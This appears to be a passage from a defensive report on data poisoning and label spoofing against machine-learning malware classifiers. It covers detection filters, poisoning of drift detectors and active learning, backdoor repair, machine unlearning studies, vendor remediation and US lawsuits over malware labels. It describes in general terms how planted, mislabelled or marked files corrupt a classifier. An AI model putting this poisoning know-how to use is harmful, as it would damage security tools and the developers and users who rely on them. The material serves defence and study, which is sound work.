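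Running a program in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what the program does, takes less expert time than manual analysis. But *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that both take too long to do for every new file. Companies would have to reserve sandboxing for the most doubtful cases.

A sandbox could expose an altered copy of the mapping app quite well. The added pattern or fragment does nothing when the app runs, so the copy should behave just like the original. The analyst still could not tell from the recording alone whether sending the user's location to a server is legitimate. Comparing the copy's behaviour with that of the developer's genuine app would be more informative. Lan and colleagues point out that some apps check for tampering, so an altered copy might behave differently for a harmless reason.

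A less demanding check compares each label with the verdicts of other classifiers, as Dolejš and colleagues did with the three-classifier filter described earlier. One of the three, which examines a file's structure, caught 94.2% of the heavily altered malware on its own. The other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%, and adding them raised the total only to 95.6%. The filter also rejected 15.5% of clean files. At that rate, it would hold back about 7,800 of the 50,500 files that Joyce and colleagues selected each week for their dataset, and these would need review.

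Using more antivirus engines is not a good substitute for an independent check. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,172 Android malware samples whose family names came from experts' technical reports. Two tools that combine the engines' labels gave the same family name as each other, but a different one from the experts, for 25.38% of the samples that both tools had labelled. Classifiers trained on the experts' labels were more than 96% accurate, compared with about 60% for those trained on the engines' labels.

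All of these samples were malware, so the errors concern the type of malware, not whether a program is harmless. But the study shows that agreement between tools is weak evidence that a label is correct if the tools rely on the same engines. Independent labels are also scarce. Bai and colleagues' collection covers almost ten years of reports but is only about 0.3% of the size of Joyce and colleagues' training set.

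### Choosing which files people check

Active learning, in which analysts label only selected files, can help against label spoofing because an analyst who examines an altered copy of the mapping app can reject the engines' label. This works only if the system selects that copy for review.

*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) describes how an attacker could also exploit the selection of apps for analysts to review, by submitting apps designed to be selected. Even if analysts label these apps correctly, training on them could gradually shift the classifier's verdicts on other programs. The paper calls defending active learning against poisoning an open problem.

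McFadden and colleagues studied untargeted poisoning and found that all three kinds of classifier could recover with active learning, though how well they recovered depended on the classifier. They leave attacks that use real altered files, and combining active learning with other defences, for further research.

Some systems use a drift detector, a model that identifies programs unlike those in the training data, to choose files for analysts to check. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked two of these detectors together with a malware classifier. In their main tests, analysts checked the 500 most unusual files, about 8% of the new files in the Windows data. The attacker added correctly labelled harmless files with a hidden mark, then put the same mark on malware so that it would pass as harmless.

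Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful. One of the detectors, CADE, compresses each program into a short summary and learns to reconstruct it from that summary. To reconstruct many different poisoned files, the model had to spread their summaries out, away from the centre of the harmless class. Malware with the same mark then also looked unusual, so the detector sent it to an analyst.

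That result does not apply to false alarms, because the attacker's labels were correct and the aim was to hide malware. A near-copy of an ordinary mapping app is not unusual, so a drift detector would seldom select it. If a company retrained only on files that analysts had checked, most of the copies would stay out of the training data. But they could get in if the company also trained on unchecked files labeled by antivirus engines.

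## Correcting a wrong verdict

No filter catches every corrupted file before training, so some wrong verdicts will reach customers. Typically a user of the mapping app sees a warning and complains to the developer, who has to find out whether the warning is wrong and which company issued it. That company can usually clear the app quickly, but repairing the classifier that flagged it is much harder.

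### Checking that the copy is genuine

The warning may be correct. Doctor Web's *Android spyware trojan targets Russian military personnel* (2025) describes spyware inside Alpine Quest, a real mapping app popular with hunters, travellers and Russian soldiers fighting in Ukraine. The attackers built the spyware into an older version of the app and offered it as a free copy of the paid edition. They set up a fake Telegram channel for the app that linked to the altered copy in a Russian app catalogue.

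Each time the altered app started, it sent the attackers the user's phone number, contacts and location, and details of the files on the phone. It could also download extra modules to steal files, and the attackers were particularly interested in the log where Alpine Quest records the user's movements. Doctor Web's library entry *Android.Spy.1292.origin* (2025) shows that the company added a detection on 4 February 2025, eleven weeks before it published its report.

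The altered copy looked and worked like the original, so users can't tell that an app is safe just because it works normally. The developer therefore needs the flagged file. If its fingerprint matches that of the official release, the copy is genuine. If the developer doesn't have a copy of that release to compare, the next best check is the signing certificate, because anyone who alters an Android app has to sign it again and normally doesn't have the developer's key.

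The source of the file matters too. Doctor Web advises people to use reputable sources, such as official app catalogues, and to check who is distributing an app. But the altered Alpine Quest was in a catalogue, so a listing is weak evidence that an app is safe. A matching fingerprint proves only that the developer released the file, and someone could have tampered with the code before the release.

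Cases like this one also complicate the search for poisoning. The label "malicious" is correct for the altered copies of Alpine Quest, but they share most of their features with the genuine app. A classifier trained on enough of them might flag the genuine app, much as it might if someone had planted harmless copies falsely labeled malicious. There is no sign that this happened to Alpine Quest.

### Finding what caused the flag

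If the copy of the app is genuine, the developer needs the name of the product that flagged it and the exact name of the detection. A VirusTotal report can show which other engines flag the file, but an engine's verdict there often differs from that of the same company's phone product. If several engines use the same unlikely family name, that suggests copying, as in the Panda case. It is best to start with the company whose engine flagged the app first, although the others may not withdraw their detections when it does.

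Only the security company can take the investigation further. A faulty signature is comparatively easy to trace. If a classifier caused the flag, an analyst needs to know which training examples pushed up the app's score:

influence of an example = app's score with the example in the training data − app's score without it

Calculating exactly how each training example affected a verdict would mean retraining the classifier once for every example. Researchers instead use influence functions, which estimate each example's effect using the model already trained. *Delta-Influence* (2024) presents a method that needs as little as one affected case to trace the wrong verdict back to the poisoned examples, then retrains without them. This would suit a complaint about a single app, but the experiments used poisoned images, not programs.

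Near-copies make the calculation misleading. In the earlier example, 100 copies labelled malicious and 12 harmless neighbours gave the mapping app a score of 0.893. Removing one copy lowers the score only to 0.892, while removing one harmless neighbour raises it to 0.901. Each copy seems to matter much less than each harmless neighbour, although the copies together are the whole cause of the wrong verdict. An analyst would do better to group similar examples and measure each group's influence.

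Once the analyst has found the examples responsible, several signs can help to distinguish targeted poisoning from ordinary error.

| Evidence | Suggests poisoning | Suggests ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples closest to the app | Many altered copies of the app, labelled malicious | Real malware that happens to share its features |
| What the added material does when a copy runs | Nothing | Steals data or does other harm |
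| Where the copies have appeared | Only on services for sharing samples | On customers' devices |
| How they arrived | In a burst, from anonymous submitters | Gradually, from several known sources |
| When the false alarm began | After retraining on the new files | After a faulty update or a new detection rule |
| What else the product wrongly flags | Mostly apps very similar to this one | Many unrelated programs |

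None of these signs is conclusive. An attacker can submit files slowly, and new malware may also appear on a sharing service before anyone finds it on a customer's device. Untargeted poisoning can cause false alarms on many unrelated programs, and so can a faulty update. The most informative sign is probably a large group of altered copies whose added material does nothing, because malware authors have little reason to make them. Retraining without those copies would show whether they caused the flag, but not whether anyone intended it.

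### Clearing the app

The company can withdraw a faulty signature within hours. If a classifier caused the false alarm, the company can add the app to an allow-list, a list of files or publishers that its product should not flag. After correcting the verdict, it can restore the copies that its product quarantined. If it restores them earlier, the next scan will remove them again.

Security companies also share information about clean files. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) describes the Clean file Metadata eXchange, which the engineering association IEEE ran as part of a support service for the antivirus industry. The exchange was meant to prevent false alarms.

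VirusTotal (2015) announced a scheme for dealing with false alarms after they occur. Under the scheme, VirusTotal marks files from trusted developers and alerts any antivirus company whose engine flags one. It also tags these files when it shares them with antivirus companies, so that the companies can ignore mistaken detections instead of copying them. But VirusTotal invited only very large software developers, so the developer of a small mapping app would probably not have qualified. It also excluded makers of adware and potentially unwanted programs.

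An allow-list that identifies files by fingerprint stops protecting the app at its next update, because the new version has a new fingerprint. Listing the developer's certificate covers updates, but it also covers malware signed with a stolen key.

Neither kind of list changes the classifier, which still gives the mapping app the same score. The product just overrides the verdict. Similar apps not on a list may still be flagged, and people may not look for the cause once the original complaint has gone away.

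The false alarm could make the training data worse, because a dataset builder may record the genuine app as malicious while engines are flagging it. That mislabeled sample would poison the data more effectively than any altered copy, since its features match the target's exactly. Correcting the stored label is therefore as important as correcting the verdict.

Another quick remedy is to roll back to an earlier version of the classifier. This works if that version predates the poison, but the product loses whatever it has since learned about new malware. If the attacker submitted one copy a week for a year, as in the earlier example about duplicate checks, every recent version may have been trained on some of the poison.

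### Removing the bad data and retraining

Deleting poisoned files from the dataset does not change a classifier that has already learned from them, as *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets* (2026) points out. The company has to retrain the classifier. If the company has removed all the poisoned files, the new classifier should be as good as one that never saw them, apart from the usual chance variation in training.

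Retraining on millions of files takes a lot of computation. The XGBoost study tries to reduce this for boosted trees, the kind of model that Joyce and colleagues trained. It builds on an earlier framework called SISA. Like Deep Partition Aggregation, SISA trains separate models on separate parts of the data, so removing an example requires retraining only the model that learned from it. This no longer saves computation if the poisoned examples are spread widely. With 100 copies scattered at random over five parts, the company would almost certainly have to retrain all five models.

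Finding all the poisoned data is a bigger problem. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data for image classifiers, then retrained without the manipulated examples they assumed a defender had found. Retraining did not remove the harm even when the defender had found 80% of them.

In the worked example, if the company finds and removes 80 of the 100 copies, the other 20 still outnumber the mapping app's 12 harmless neighbours. The score falls from 0.89 to 0.63, and the classifier still flags the app at a threshold of 0.5. Adding the genuine app to the training data with the correct label would lower the score only to 20/33, or 0.61. The company would have to give the genuine app the weight of eight examples to lower the score to 0.5, where the classifier no longer flags it.

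The search may be easier for a falsely flagged app than it was in the image experiments. Goel and colleagues assumed that the defender had found a random sample of the manipulated images and did not know what kind of manipulation to look for. A company investigating a complaint about the mapping app knows which app was targeted and can search the training data for anything similar to it. If the attack depends on near-copies, that search should find most of them, but nobody appears to have tested this on a malware classifier.

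### Repairing the trained model

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without full retraining. Much of the research responds to privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. Removing poisoned data is harder, because the company has to correct the model's behaviour and may not know which examples to remove.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. Even with the complete list of poisoned examples, no method removed the effects of every type of poison, and a method's success depended on the task. The paper concluded that the methods were not yet "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining.

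One of their tests used poison that did no harm, so that they could detect even faint traces of it. They added random noise to some training examples and kept a record of the noise. After unlearning, they calculated for each of these examples

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where ξ is the recorded noise, ε is its typical size and g is the direction in which a small change to the example would most increase the model's error. The dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the model has no trace of the noise, I averages about zero. A higher average means that the model still depends on examples it was supposed to forget. A company could use the same test to check an unlearning method before relying on it, but not to find poison that somebody else had planted.

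Goel and colleagues had some success with Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parts of a model that matter most to the poisoned examples. It removed a backdoor when the defender had found only 10% of the poison. But it lowered the model's overall accuracy, and it failed completely when the researchers had swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Swapped labels are closer to the mapping app's problem because they cause wrong verdicts on unaltered inputs.

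*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on this method for backdoors, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Even the smaller loss could be far too large for an antivirus product. If correcting the verdict on one app lowered a malware classifier's accuracy on harmless files by 1.41 percentage points, the classifier would raise 14,100 extra false alarms in a scan of a million harmless files, compared with a total of 1,000 at the usual target rate of 0.1%.

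*PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant success, repairing neural networks that classify Windows and Android malware. The defender needs a set of clean files about 1% the size of the training data, but doesn't need to know anything about the poison. The method finds the neurons most important to the backdoor, then trains the network further on the clean files, reversing the usual weight updates for those neurons and updating the rest normally. This cut the attack success rate from about 100% to almost zero, while the other repair methods in the comparison left it above 90%.

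But the attacks in that study made marked malware look harmless. Nguyen and colleagues' method relies on a backdoored network reacting differently to malware with and without the mark. A mapping app wrongly flagged because of near-copies planted in the training data has no mark, so there may be no separate group of neurons to correct. The method also does not apply directly to boosted trees, which have no neurons.

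| Study | What the defender has | Type of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | All the poisoned examples | Several types, in images and text | No method removed every type |
| *MUBox* (2025) | All the poisoned examples | False labels and backdoors, in images | Varied with the type and amount of poison |
| Goel and colleagues | 10% to 100% of the poisoned examples | Backdoors and swapped labels, in images | One method removed a backdoor but failed on swapped labels |
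| Schoepf and Foster | Some of the poisoned examples | Backdoors | Smaller loss of accuracy than with the earlier method |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A small set of clean files | Backdoors in malware classifiers | Attack success fell to almost zero |

None of these studies tested a repair for a harmless program wrongly flagged because of label spoofing. The results for false and swapped labels are more relevant than those for backdoors, but less encouraging. In *MUBox*, for instance, one method kept the model accurate after unlearning 2,500 images with false labels but not after unlearning 5,000. For now, a company that can find the corrupted files would do better to retrain.

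### What Microsoft changed in 2013

Microsoft's response to the crafted clean files of March 2013 is the best publicly documented repair. Jia and Batchelder describe a correction that took eight hours. Microsoft then changed its systems, and the slides by Batchelder and Jia list the changes.

Microsoft began to detect crafted clean files automatically. For these files, it replaced proactive signatures with static ones, which are meant to match a particular file. To prevent mix-ups like the one with the junk file, it also required static signatures to match a much longer file fingerprint.

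Microsoft also began watching for anomalies in the reports it receives from customers' computers, because an attacker could send false reports to make a file look widespread or to damage its reputation. It paid particular attention to computers that reported through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, because the attacker had submitted files that way. About one in 100,000 of its customers' computers used Tor. These seemed to be infected four times as often as others, but Microsoft found no sign of false reports.

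Other changes dealt with trust between companies. Microsoft's sample-sharing rules began to require suppliers to state where a file came from, which is called attestation. Its automated systems also stopped giving "credit" for detections, apparently meaning that a file no longer became more important just because other engines had flagged it. Microsoft raised the problem with other companies and listed a joint working group among its changes.

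Batchelder and Jia don't measure how well the changes worked, and the attack of December 2013 succeeded despite them. Attestation also depends on the honesty and care of the supplier, who may not know where an anonymous file came from.

A company can help protect a classifier by keeping crafted files out of the training data and asking suppliers where their samples came from. But requiring an exact match with a known file would defeat the purpose of a classifier.

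### What developers can do now

VirusTotal's *I am experiencing a false positive* explains that the service produces no verdicts of its own and cannot change those of other companies. It advises developers to have the file analysed again, in case the company has already fixed the error, and then to contact each company that still flags it. VirusTotal's *False Positive Contacts* lists forms and email addresses for this. AV-Comparatives' *Dealing with False Positives* has a similar list and recommends sending the name of the product, the file it flagged and any supporting evidence.

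Few companies seem to publish response times. The security company TEHTRIS does, but in *False positive / False negative* it promises only an answer in "hours to weeks", with longer waits more likely for programs that look strange. TEHTRIS also treats a request as incomplete if VirusTotal has no record of the file, so the developer may have to upload an unreleased program to a service that shares files with many companies. Malloc took almost two weeks to clear one app with five companies, which is within TEHTRIS's range.

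A developer has reason to get even the last few detections corrected, because they can affect future classifiers even if people sensibly disregard them. Google Threat Intelligence's *False Positive Contacts* tells users that even five flags out of 60 do not automatically mean that a file is bad, but that many can be enough for a dataset builder to label the file malicious.

Developers can reduce the risk of a false alarm by signing their programs. Microsoft tells developers that it judges files partly by the reputation of the certificate used to sign them, and judges certificates by the files signed with them. More expensive "extended validation" certificates used to bring an immediate good reputation with SmartScreen, Microsoft's download filter, but Microsoft ended this in 2020. Microsoft also recommends publishing through the Microsoft Store and avoiding non-commercial tools for obfuscating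 code. Developers can dispute a detection through Microsoft's security portal.

Microsoft warns that if one file gets a poor reputation, for example because a product detects it as malware, all files signed with the same certificate inherit that reputation. A wrong verdict on the mapping app could therefore spread to the developer's other programs. Microsoft advises developers not to share certificates between programs, which would limit the damage but make it harder for a new program to earn trust.

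According to VirusTotal's *Software Publishers*, developers can upload their files to a service called Monitor, which regularly rescans them with the latest versions of the antivirus engines. If an engine flags a file, Monitor alerts the developer and the antivirus company. VirusTotal's overview of the service contrasts this with contacting each company through its own form and hoping for a quick response.

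When VirusTotal launched Monitor as a paid service in 2018, it told SecurityWeek that the service was "not a free pass to get any file whitelisted", and that antivirus companies might keep some detections. It also promised to share uploaded files only with the companies whose engines flagged them. Monitor can alert a developer to a false alarm before customers notice, but it can't show whether poisoned training data caused the error.

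### Suing over a malware label

American courts have considered whether a software maker can sue because a security product flagged its software. The main obstacle is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects security vendors that help users block material the vendor or the user considers objectionable.

In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the western United States, applied this protection to security software. Kaspersky Lab had classified Zango's programs as adware, and Zango sued because Kaspersky's software interfered with customers' use of them. The court ruled for Kaspersky Lab. Zango had shut down a few months before the ruling, according to law professor Eric Goldman in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*.

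Ten years later, the Ninth Circuit limited section 230's protection in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019). Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell security software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. In late 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began to flag two of Enigma's main programs as potentially unwanted. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes wanted to take its customers. The court held that section 230 does not protect a company that blocks software out of "anticompetitive animus", meaning a wish to harm a competitor. It noted that Zango had never argued that its software was unobjectionable, so the earlier case had not settled how much freedom security companies have to decide what to block. The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes' appeal.

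The case returned to the Ninth Circuit over whether Malwarebytes' labels were facts or opinions. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), the majority held that "malicious" and "threat" are factual claims when a security company applies them to a competitor's program, because people can check whether a program is malware. Enigma could therefore sue for false advertising over those words. The judges considered "potentially unwanted program" too vague to be a factual claim. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, arguing that all three labels were opinions and that the ruling would discourage security companies from flagging programs.

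On 6 June 2024, the trial court in the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the remaining claims in *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*. It accepted that a warning could count as advertising if it appeared in a free trial next to a button for buying the full product. The court had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Malwarebytes's labels were false. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, expects the decision to stop security companies from flagging one another's products even when a warning is justified. Goldman is not neutral, having helped represent law professors who filed a brief supporting Malwarebytes. There appears to be no later published ruling.

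These rulings offer little help to the developer of a mapping app. The app does not compete with antivirus software, and an antivirus company misled by someone else's corrupted files has no wish to harm a competitor. Section 230 would therefore probably protect the company in the Ninth Circuit, even if its label was plainly false. The developer could try to sue whoever planted the files, but would first have to find out who did it.
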